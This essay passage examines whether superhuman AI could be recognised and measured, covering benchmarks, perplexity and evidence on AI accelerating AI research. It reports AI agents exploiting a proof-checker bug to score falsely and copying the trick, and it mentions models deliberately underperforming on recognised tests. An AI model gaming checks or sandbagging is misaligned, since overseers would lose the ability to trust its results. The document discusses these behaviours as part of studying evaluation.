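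Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, uses the term "conscious exotica" for beings that are conscious but extremely different from anything in Earth's biology. He calls the region beyond them, where minds are too strange for people to understand, the "void of inscrutability". Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds* describes his later work, in which he asks whether any idea of consciousness could fit today's chatbots, which have no bodies.

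His main concern is consciousness, which is different from ability. Chemists could recognise that an AI was better than they were at designing catalysts without knowing whether it had any experiences. People could notice a superintelligence by its work even if they could never tell whether it was conscious.

Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) imagines people failing to recognise a machine's ability itself. The United States builds a computer, Golem, to plan its wars, but Golem loses interest in military strategy and lectures scientists about humanity and itself. It has to simplify its thoughts and adopt something like a personality so that they can follow. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, does not talk to people at all, and eventually Golem falls silent too.

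While Golem is lecturing, its audience has good evidence of superior intelligence, even if they understand little of what it says. Once it is silent, they cannot tell whether it has advanced beyond them or broken down. The claim that a superintelligence exists but never does anything people can check is therefore unfalsifiable. Such a machine is also an unlikely outcome of commercial development, because companies that wanted useful work would probably retrain or replace a machine that did none.

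The definition of ASI limits how alien it could be, because a system that could not do human tasks would not qualify, however sophisticated it was. An ASI could still be very strange in other ways. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a society of ASIs might consist of huge numbers of nearly identical agents that constantly share what they know, or of very different specialists trading in a market.

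They also describe an idea from Marcus Hutter, in which digital minds live in a virtual world and want only more computers from the physical one. As these minds sped up, the outside world would seem to them to slow down greatly, and people outside would find events in the virtual world too fast to follow. Reading the minds' messages might not help, since perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it.

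The appliance company could become just as hard to follow if its agents stopped writing to each other in English and exchanged strings of numbers instead. People can often see what a system achieves without understanding how it works. An inspector might never find out why the agents had changed the shape of a kettle, but tests could still show that the new one cost less, used less electricity and lasted longer.

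### Would machines think in human concepts?

How strange an AI would be depends partly on whether it uses concepts like ours. Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication forces people, but not machines, to form deep abstractions. He bases this on what he calls the embodiment factor, the amount of information a system can process internally divided by the rate at which it can exchange information with the outside world. This factor is very high for people and low for machines.

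Lawrence estimates that people communicate at about 2,000 bits a minute, so they have to pack a lot of meaning into a few words and rely on their listeners to fill in the rest. An ordinary one-gigabit network connection carries 60 billion bits a minute, or 30 million times as much. Machines could therefore send each other the raw data, and any abstractions they formed might be very different from ours.

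But limited memory, like slow communication, is a reason to form abstractions. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 37 tokens for each number. It could not store all the text word for word, so it had to find general patterns. People also wrote the text for other people, and it is full of the abstractions that slow human communication produced.

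Lawrence's argument is more convincing for future systems that learn mainly from sensors, simulations or each other, because they would have less contact with human language and could exchange their internal data directly.

Researchers can test part of this by looking inside models. For *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave many models the same items and recorded which items each model represented as most similar. More capable models tended to agree more, even when one processed text and the other images. The researchers suggested that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. However, agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement.

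Some of that convergence may come from how it is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that a network's size can raise its similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Models may also agree because developers train them on much of the same material. Agreement between models does not show that they think like people.

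Studies comparing AI models' concepts with people's give mixed results. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out. The models organised objects in ways that people could interpret and that resembled human concepts. But Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found that language models matched broad human categories but missed finer distinctions, such as how typical an example is (most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin).

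A model can also use human concepts in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one instead.

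These studies count against the idea that today's models are wholly alien. They are weaker evidence about ASI, particularly if developers rely less on human text to train it.

### The AI effect

People may also fail to recognise advanced AI because they change their standards. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He added that we are hardly tempted to call something intelligent if we can explain and predict its behaviour.

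Pamela McCorduck described a pattern now called the AI effect in her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*. Whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it was not really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Danzig's explanation, similar to Turing's, is that people regard a system as "just computation" when they can easily understand and predict it. He thinks a Go program's victory over a top player impressed people partly because the program made a move that no human could have foreseen or explained. If he is right, strangeness can make a machine seem more intelligent, and the AI effect might be weaker for a superintelligence that nobody understood than it was for a checkers program.

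Changing a standard can be reasonable. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes be too bored to play. After Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, he said he used to think chess required thought, and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so Hofstadter had learned that chess was a poor test of general ability.

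The AI effect concerns what people call a machine, not what it can do, so it does not imply that progress will stop. A sceptic's position becomes unfalsifiable if they treat any success by a machine as evidence that the test was flawed.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think AGI has already arrived without much notice. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested on the *Big Technology Podcast* that AGI had gone "whooshing by" and had changed the world surprisingly little so far. He proposed moving on to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one using AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory.

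Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego made a more detailed case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that current language models already qualify as AGI by reasonable standards. General intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, they wrote, since no person has either. They also pointed out that people who chatted with GPT-4.5 in a Turing test took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

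In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought AGI had been achieved. Fridman had defined it as AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that the company would not have to last, and said there was no chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. A popular app that made a fortune and then disappeared could meet Huang's version of the standard. The appliance company, which stays ahead for ten years, would be much stronger evidence of general ability.

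Other researchers disagree that AGI has arrived. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognitive ability. GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Later models are much more capable, but continual learning is still a weakness.

Whether current AI matches a typical person depends on which tasks count. It easily does on written exams, but not on work that requires months of accumulated experience. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* also notes that definitions of AGI keep shifting as machines learn new skills. It suggests that, for superintelligence, the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign and improve itself.

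If AGI has already arrived, as some claim, the period since then is evidence about what follows it. AI continued to improve in 2026, when it settled several famous mathematical problems, but it has not become superhuman in virtually all domains. Those who date AGI to 2025 should therefore also conclude that ASI does not follow within months.

The AI effect might also lead people to attribute the appliance company's success to cheap labour and good logistics software. They could guard against this by agreeing on a test in advance, such as requiring companies without human staff to outperform the best human firms in ten unrelated industries, with the same starting capital. A sceptic who accepted the test and then dismissed a success as mere computation would be disputing only the word "intelligence".

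## Whether superhuman general ability could be detected

Genewein and colleagues ask whether people would recognise an ASI if they had access to one. They give two reasons why people might not. The tasks people gave it might be too ordinary to show what it could do, and no existing test measures general ability above the human level. They call the difficulty of building such a test the evaluation problem.

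### Why ordinary tests stop working

Easy tasks hide differences in ability. If one system makes a mistake in one of every 100 routine emails and another in one of every 1,000, there is a one-in-three chance that both will write 100 emails without a mistake. A much longer trial would show which is more reliable, but not whether either could design a fusion reactor. A test for superhuman ability has to use tasks open-ended enough for extra ability to improve the result.

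Difficult exams are a better measure of ability, but only until AI masters them. Genewein and colleagues report that models are quickly approaching human-level scores on demanding tests of science, programming and advanced mathematics. Near the top of the scale, possible errors in the answer key also make scores hard to interpret. If an AI's answers differ from the key on five questions out of 100, the AI may have made five mistakes, or the experts who wrote the key may have. Finding out which requires a better expert or an independent way to check.

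Researchers can extend the scale by combining tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that jointly estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of tests. An old model and a new one may have no useful test in common, because the old one fails every test hard enough to challenge the new one, but models in between can link them. In simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of AI progress within two to three months.

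This method does not limit the scale to the human level. But Epoch AI acknowledges in its article on the method, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that the method inherits most of the limitations of the tests it combines. If the best systems all got full marks on every test, the method could not rank them. Measuring superhuman ability this way requires a steady supply of problems that are too hard for current AI but have answers someone can check.

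### Where people can check the answer

People can often check an answer that they could not have found themselves. The cost of doing so varies enormously between fields:

| Field | How people find out whether an answer is good | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs play each other | Minutes or hours of computing |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker tests every step | Minutes or hours of computing |
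| Forecasting | Events happen or don't | Weeks to years of waiting |
| Medicine | Patients take part in a trial | Years of work and a great deal of money |
| Strategy, art and public policy | No agreed method | |

Chess programs can be rated by their results against each other, without human judges. A program favoured ten to one over the world champion is 400 rating points stronger, and a second program favoured ten to one over the first is 800 points stronger than the champion, even if no human has played it or understands its moves. But a highly rated program can still have weaknesses. In 2023, an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, repeatedly beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that another program had found by searching for flaws in its play.

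In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. It can therefore verify a proof that no person has understood. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because no even prime is greater than 2. Checking the statement is usually much easier than checking the proof, which may be thousands of times longer.

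Forecasts can also be scored without a judge, but telling good forecasters from slightly worse ones takes time and many questions. If one forecaster correctly gives events a 70 percent chance and another gives them 60 percent, it would take about 340 independent questions before the expected gap between their Brier scores was twice its standard error. If the questions were about events several years away, developers would probably have replaced the AI before the results came in.

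Strategy and policy are much harder to judge. A government that follows an AI's advice on taxes will see what happens, but not what would have happened under a different policy. Experts can compare two proposals they could not have written, but they may prefer the more persuasive one to the better one. In art, as Genewein and colleagues note, tastes differ between groups, and people may recognise a work's value only much later.

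Judging an AI's general ability by its results in chess, mathematics and programming would be risky, because the fields that people can measure best are also likely to be the ones where AI is strongest. A system could be superhuman in all three and still be mediocre at strategy.

### Why no test can work for every program

A theoretical result seems to make detection hopeless. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, because that would require simulating a program that might run any other program. In the 2021 journal version, they add that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

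The reasoning builds on Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop:

1. Assume that someone has a perfect detector, which reads the code of any program and correctly reports whether it is superintelligent.
2. Take any program P, and a program S that is known to be superintelligent.
3. Write a new program that first runs P and, if P ever stops, behaves exactly like S.
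4. If P stops, the new program is superintelligent. If P runs forever, the new program never does anything useful.
5. The detector's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. Since this would work for every P, it contradicts Turing's proof, and the perfect detector cannot exist.

The argument is sound if a superintelligent program is possible, but it has little to do with intelligence. If S is a pocket calculator instead, the same steps prove that no general procedure can decide whether a program adds correctly, yet people can still test calculators.

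The proof shows that no detector can be right about every program, including programs built to defeat it. But a tester needs to judge only the systems that developers have made, and the proof doesn't rule out strong evidence about those. Anyone can run a system on a difficult problem and see whether it produces a solution within a fixed time. A program that might sit idle for a thousand years before becoming brilliant can be counted as failing the test.

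### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a program to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data (Pachocki, November 2026). He wants developers to track progress by comparing their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and requires no judges or exam questions.

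For example, suppose a text has three words, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing each one. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

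overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's results. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. People might therefore see from a fall in perplexity that a model had become much more capable without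 knowing what it could now do.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own results. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. He argued that loss measures only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also objected that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

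Comparisons between models support Kaplan's first objection. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models. About half of their progress would therefore not show up in perplexity, though the leading companies' models may differ.

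Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how a developer could game pre-training perplexity. An extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would assign zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because they think developers could improve the standard over time.

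Even honest comparisons between companies are difficult, because models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the whole word still has a probability of 1/16, but the perplexity per token is only 4. Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models would look better than OpenAI's because they use many more tokens per word. Taylor and McCoy found in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that differences in tokenization can change the results by up to 21.6 percent, and they propose a correction.

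Even a fair measure of perplexity might fail to distinguish one superhuman system from another. Genewein and colleagues expect this of any test based on predicting human-written data. But some human writing takes superhuman ability to predict. For instance, predicting an experiment's results from its methods might require knowledge that no scientist had beforehand.

But the words that report such results are rare. If they make up one in 10,000 tokens, and a model goes from giving them a 1 percent chance to being certain of them, its log-perplexity falls by less than 0.0005. OpenAI's figure has recently been falling by about 0.156 a year, according to Cotra and colleagues. The effect of an enormous scientific advance could therefore be too small to notice among ordinary improvements. Researchers could test models on only the important words, but someone would have to choose those words, just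 as someone has to choose the questions for any other exam.

### Does solving a problem show understanding?

Mathematicians have argued over another measure, the number of famous problems that AI can solve. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas. But they call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and argue that companies harm mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

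They explain that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would study and simplify the new methods until students could learn them from a textbook. Companies often rush to announce solutions found by AI before there has been time to write them up properly or identify the new ideas.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, chose not to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but does not accept that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while for others it is the reverse.

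*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a stronger objection from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and argues that formally verified AI proofs would give them more results to use. In the other response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

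The medallists are right that a proof now provides less information about its author. A person who solved a famous problem almost certainly understood it deeply and could explain it, but the same may not be true of an AI. Its solutions are direct evidence that it can solve problems, but much weaker evidence that it can ask good questions or develop a theory that others can use. An ASI would have to outperform mathematicians at those tasks too.

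Researchers could test some of this by giving one group of students an AI's explanation of a theorem and another group an expert's, then seeing which group solved more new problems. In a similar experiment, researchers taught AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters. But such a test can measure only ideas that people can learn, so it might miss an AI's most advanced ones.

### Tests that could go beyond the human level

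Genewein and colleagues suggest several tests in which human performance would not be the upper limit. One would extend the method behind chess ratings to other contests between AI systems, such as negotiating or attacking and defending computer networks. The test would automatically become harder as the competitors improved. But a contest measures only the abilities that help to beat an opponent, and Genewein and colleagues say researchers would also need superhuman tests of cooperation.

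AI could also set problems for other AI to solve. This works well when a problem is much easier to create than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and give the product to another program to factor. The first program already has the answer, even though it might not have been able to factor the product itself. Few questions in history or management are like this, and an AI that sets the questions might overlook the same things as the AI that answers them.

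In a compression test, a system has to find the shortest description of some data. A million digits of π take up about 3.3 million bits if a computer encodes them as random digits, but a short program can calculate them all. A system that finds the pattern can therefore compress them far more than one that doesn't. Genewein and colleagues mention SuperARC, a test that generates tasks at different levels of Kolmogorov complexity. Such tasks have no upper limit on difficulty and don't have to come from human writing.

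No program can find the shortest possible description of every piece of data, so testers will often not know the best possible score. They can still compare two systems, because the one that produces the shorter correct description scores higher. It remains uncertain whether a system that excels at finding patterns in artificial data would also be good at running a hospital.

Economic output would measure practical ability more directly. Researchers could look at how much AI increases productivity, or how well a company without human staff performs against human firms. These measures would cover strategy and management, which are hard to test separately. But companies also succeed because of luck, capital or favourable laws. If developers launched 1,000 AI companies and reported only the most successful one, its AI would look brilliant even if it had no special talent for business.

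Another test is to give an AI an open-ended goal, such as making scientific discoveries. General ability would help, and there is no maximum score. However, discoveries are infrequent, so the results would be slow and noisy. A combination of tests would be more convincing than any single one, because a system that excelled at all of them would be unlikely to owe its success to one trick.

A good result on any of these tests is stronger evidence than a bad one, because a system that recognised a test might deliberately do badly. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them.

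### How poor measurement could slow progress

Developers need good tests to improve AI as well as to recognise what they have built. A company might try 100 changes to a model, half of which make it better and half of which make it worse by the same amount. If its tests classify 90 percent of each kind correctly, the company would keep 45 good changes and five bad ones, a net gain of 40. If they classify only 60 percent correctly, it would keep 30 good changes and 20 bad ones, a net gain of 10. Progress would be a quarter as fast with the same ideas and computing power.

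AI that did its own research would face the same problem, and it might also learn to exploit faults in the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Judged by their scores, the agents would have appeared to be making rapid progress in mathematics, although they had only found a way to cheat.

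Some of the other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues concluded that the agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. AI could therefore help supervise other AI, although Genewein and colleagues warn that the supervisors would have to resist persuasion and collusion.

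The evaluation problem probably won't stop progress everywhere. Developers can still measure how much computing power a training run needs, how fast a program runs and whether a proof is correct, and improvements in these areas would help them build better AI. Progress would probably slow most in subjects such as strategy and policy, where even experts would struggle to tell whether a new model gave better advice than the last. Because ASI has to excel in virtually all domains, poor measurement in these subjects could delay it even as AI research sped up.

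## How far AI now speeds up AI research

AI research is easier to measure than strategy or policy, because developers can measure the computing power a model needs and compare its test scores with those of earlier models. The argument from self-improvement depends on this field. Useful AI assistants are not enough for that argument, because progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Several groups published relevant measurements in 2026, and the results conflict.

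### Four kinds of help

AI can do four kinds of work in a research group:

- It can write code, turning a researcher's idea into a working program.
- It can run experiments, which means starting training runs, watching for faults and recording the results.
- It can choose experiments, deciding which are worth the computing power and what to conclude from them.
- It can invent methods, such as a new way to train a model.

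Epoch AI has made a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

A company could automate all its coding and still rely on people for every new method. Its researchers would test ideas sooner, but progress would then depend on how quickly they came up with ideas worth testing. Evidence that AI can invent methods would therefore strengthen the case for a self-sustaining loop much more than evidence that it can write code.

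### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on research tasks that people gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of these tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March.

The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest figure at $23,000.

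eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It also reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, as more researchers used OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's computing power had also grown substantially, so the agent may not account for most of the increase.

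These are a company's figures about its own products, and completed tasks are not always useful. METR's *Notes* report that, in a check on a standard programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

### Why 46 percent of tasks is not 46 percent more progress

Suppose a group has 100 tasks that each take three hours, or 300 hours of work in total. If agents complete 46 of them without adding any time and people do the rest as before, 162 hours remain, so the work goes about 1.85 times as fast. At March's success rate of 23 percent, it would go 1.3 times as fast.

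The real gain could be smaller. If people spent half an hour checking each of the agents' 100 attempts, the total would be 212 hours and the work would go only 1.4 times as fast. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If those tasks made up half of their work and the other half took as long as before, their work overall would go only 1.3 times as fast, even if checking took no time.

The speedup could also be larger, because an agent that fails to finish a task may still do most of it, and agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. The gain also grows faster as less human work remains. Raising the share of tasks that need no human time from 46 to 90 percent would take the group from 1.85 times to ten times its original speed, and raising it to 95 percent would take the group to 20 times. Steady improvement in agents could therefore have modest effects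 for years and then very large ones.

When researchers work faster, progress speeds up by less, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each, researchers who work 1.85 times as fast on the same chips make progress only 1.36 times as fast.

Measuring the speedup by counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

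A reader of Kwa's analysis pointed out that if coding had taken half of a researcher's time and each project needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would at most double the number of projects, and with it the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in code means either that coding can replace much of the other work or that many of the extra lines add little. Another commenter described a group that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

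Asking researchers how much faster they work is not a reliable alternative. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report for its small sample, its wording and its coarse questions. It also cited its own earlier research, which found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### Choosing experiments

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them. The person or AI system being tested describes an experiment, and a fixed coding agent writes all the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of computing time.

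Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each of eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data and improving a language model. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a model needs about 17 hours of computing time to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. A run by the model cost $282 on average, and a run by an expert cost $9,123. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

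The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' results after the full 40 hours, has doubled at a steady rate of about once every 14.6 months. Recent models reach good solutions much sooner, but improve on them only a little in the remaining time.

The tasks also leave out some of the hardest parts of research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and supplied a quick, accurate score. When they withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks were too few to rule out chance. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, because they rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied.

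None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined published methods, and some modified them. The human experts invented nothing either, so this is weak evidence that AI lacks an ability that researchers have. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent and test a new method.

### Answering open research questions

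Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

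They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including fixing broken computers and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The failures were in judgement. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after tests on small datasets and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing direction.

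Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who consider AI a normal technology, helped run the study, but the team published the reviews so others can check the judgement. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. The study did not test the newer models that did best on TasteVal.

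Opus 4.8, the model that failed here, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal. So it was close to expert level when someone else had set the problem and supplied a score, but far below it when it had to decide for itself what would answer the question. If most of AI companies' gains come from improving scores on clear measures, AI may already be able to do much of the work. If the gains depend on a few new ideas, people will remain the bottleneck for longer. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know which is closer to the truth.

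### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Another approach is to measure whether AI itself is improving faster. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test results, computing power, staffing and use of AI. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks.

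Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less specialised for tests than its competitors'.

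METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

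Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better software. If each contributes half and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double.
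2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows as before, researchers must work nine times as fast to triple software progress.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the assumptions in the first two steps to METR's range of estimates, with all the acceleration attributed to AI.

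| Overall progress compared with before | Software progress | Speed at which researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times as fast | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Anthropic's staff informally report that they work about 12 times as fast with internal models. This fits Cotra's estimate, but such reports are unreliable. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

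Anthropic's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that this may have come from Anthropic making the same improvement in training that OpenAI had made earlier, rather than from AI agents. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that doubling to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time.

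Epoch AI also found that progress on three of the four measures it examined accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which Epoch says reinforcement learning had not focused on. This supports the idea that a new training method can speed up progress on many tests without AI systems helping with the research.

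METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, saying that causes other than AI were probably important in late 2025. They disagree about why Anthropic's progress remained fast in 2026. METR has seen evidence on this that nostalgebraist has not, but readers have to take METR's interpretation on trust.

### What the fall in pretraining loss means

The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss began in February 2026. OpenAI's agents were becoming much more useful at about that time, so they may have helped find better training methods. But Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, which suggests AI's largest contributions may still be to come.

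gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that requires no AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then fix its earlier problems, apply the accumulated ideas and use computing power that it had not yet put into pretraining.

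A backlog like this can look like a dramatic acceleration. Suppose a group finds one improvement a month for two years but puts all 24 into models released over three months. Its models will gain eight improvements a month in those months, although the pace of its research has not changed.

The ECI shows no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesised in a note on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers. That skill affects capability scores but not loss. If they are right, the fall in loss could be real and still overstate how much faster the models' practical abilities are growing.

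### One jump or a growing loop?

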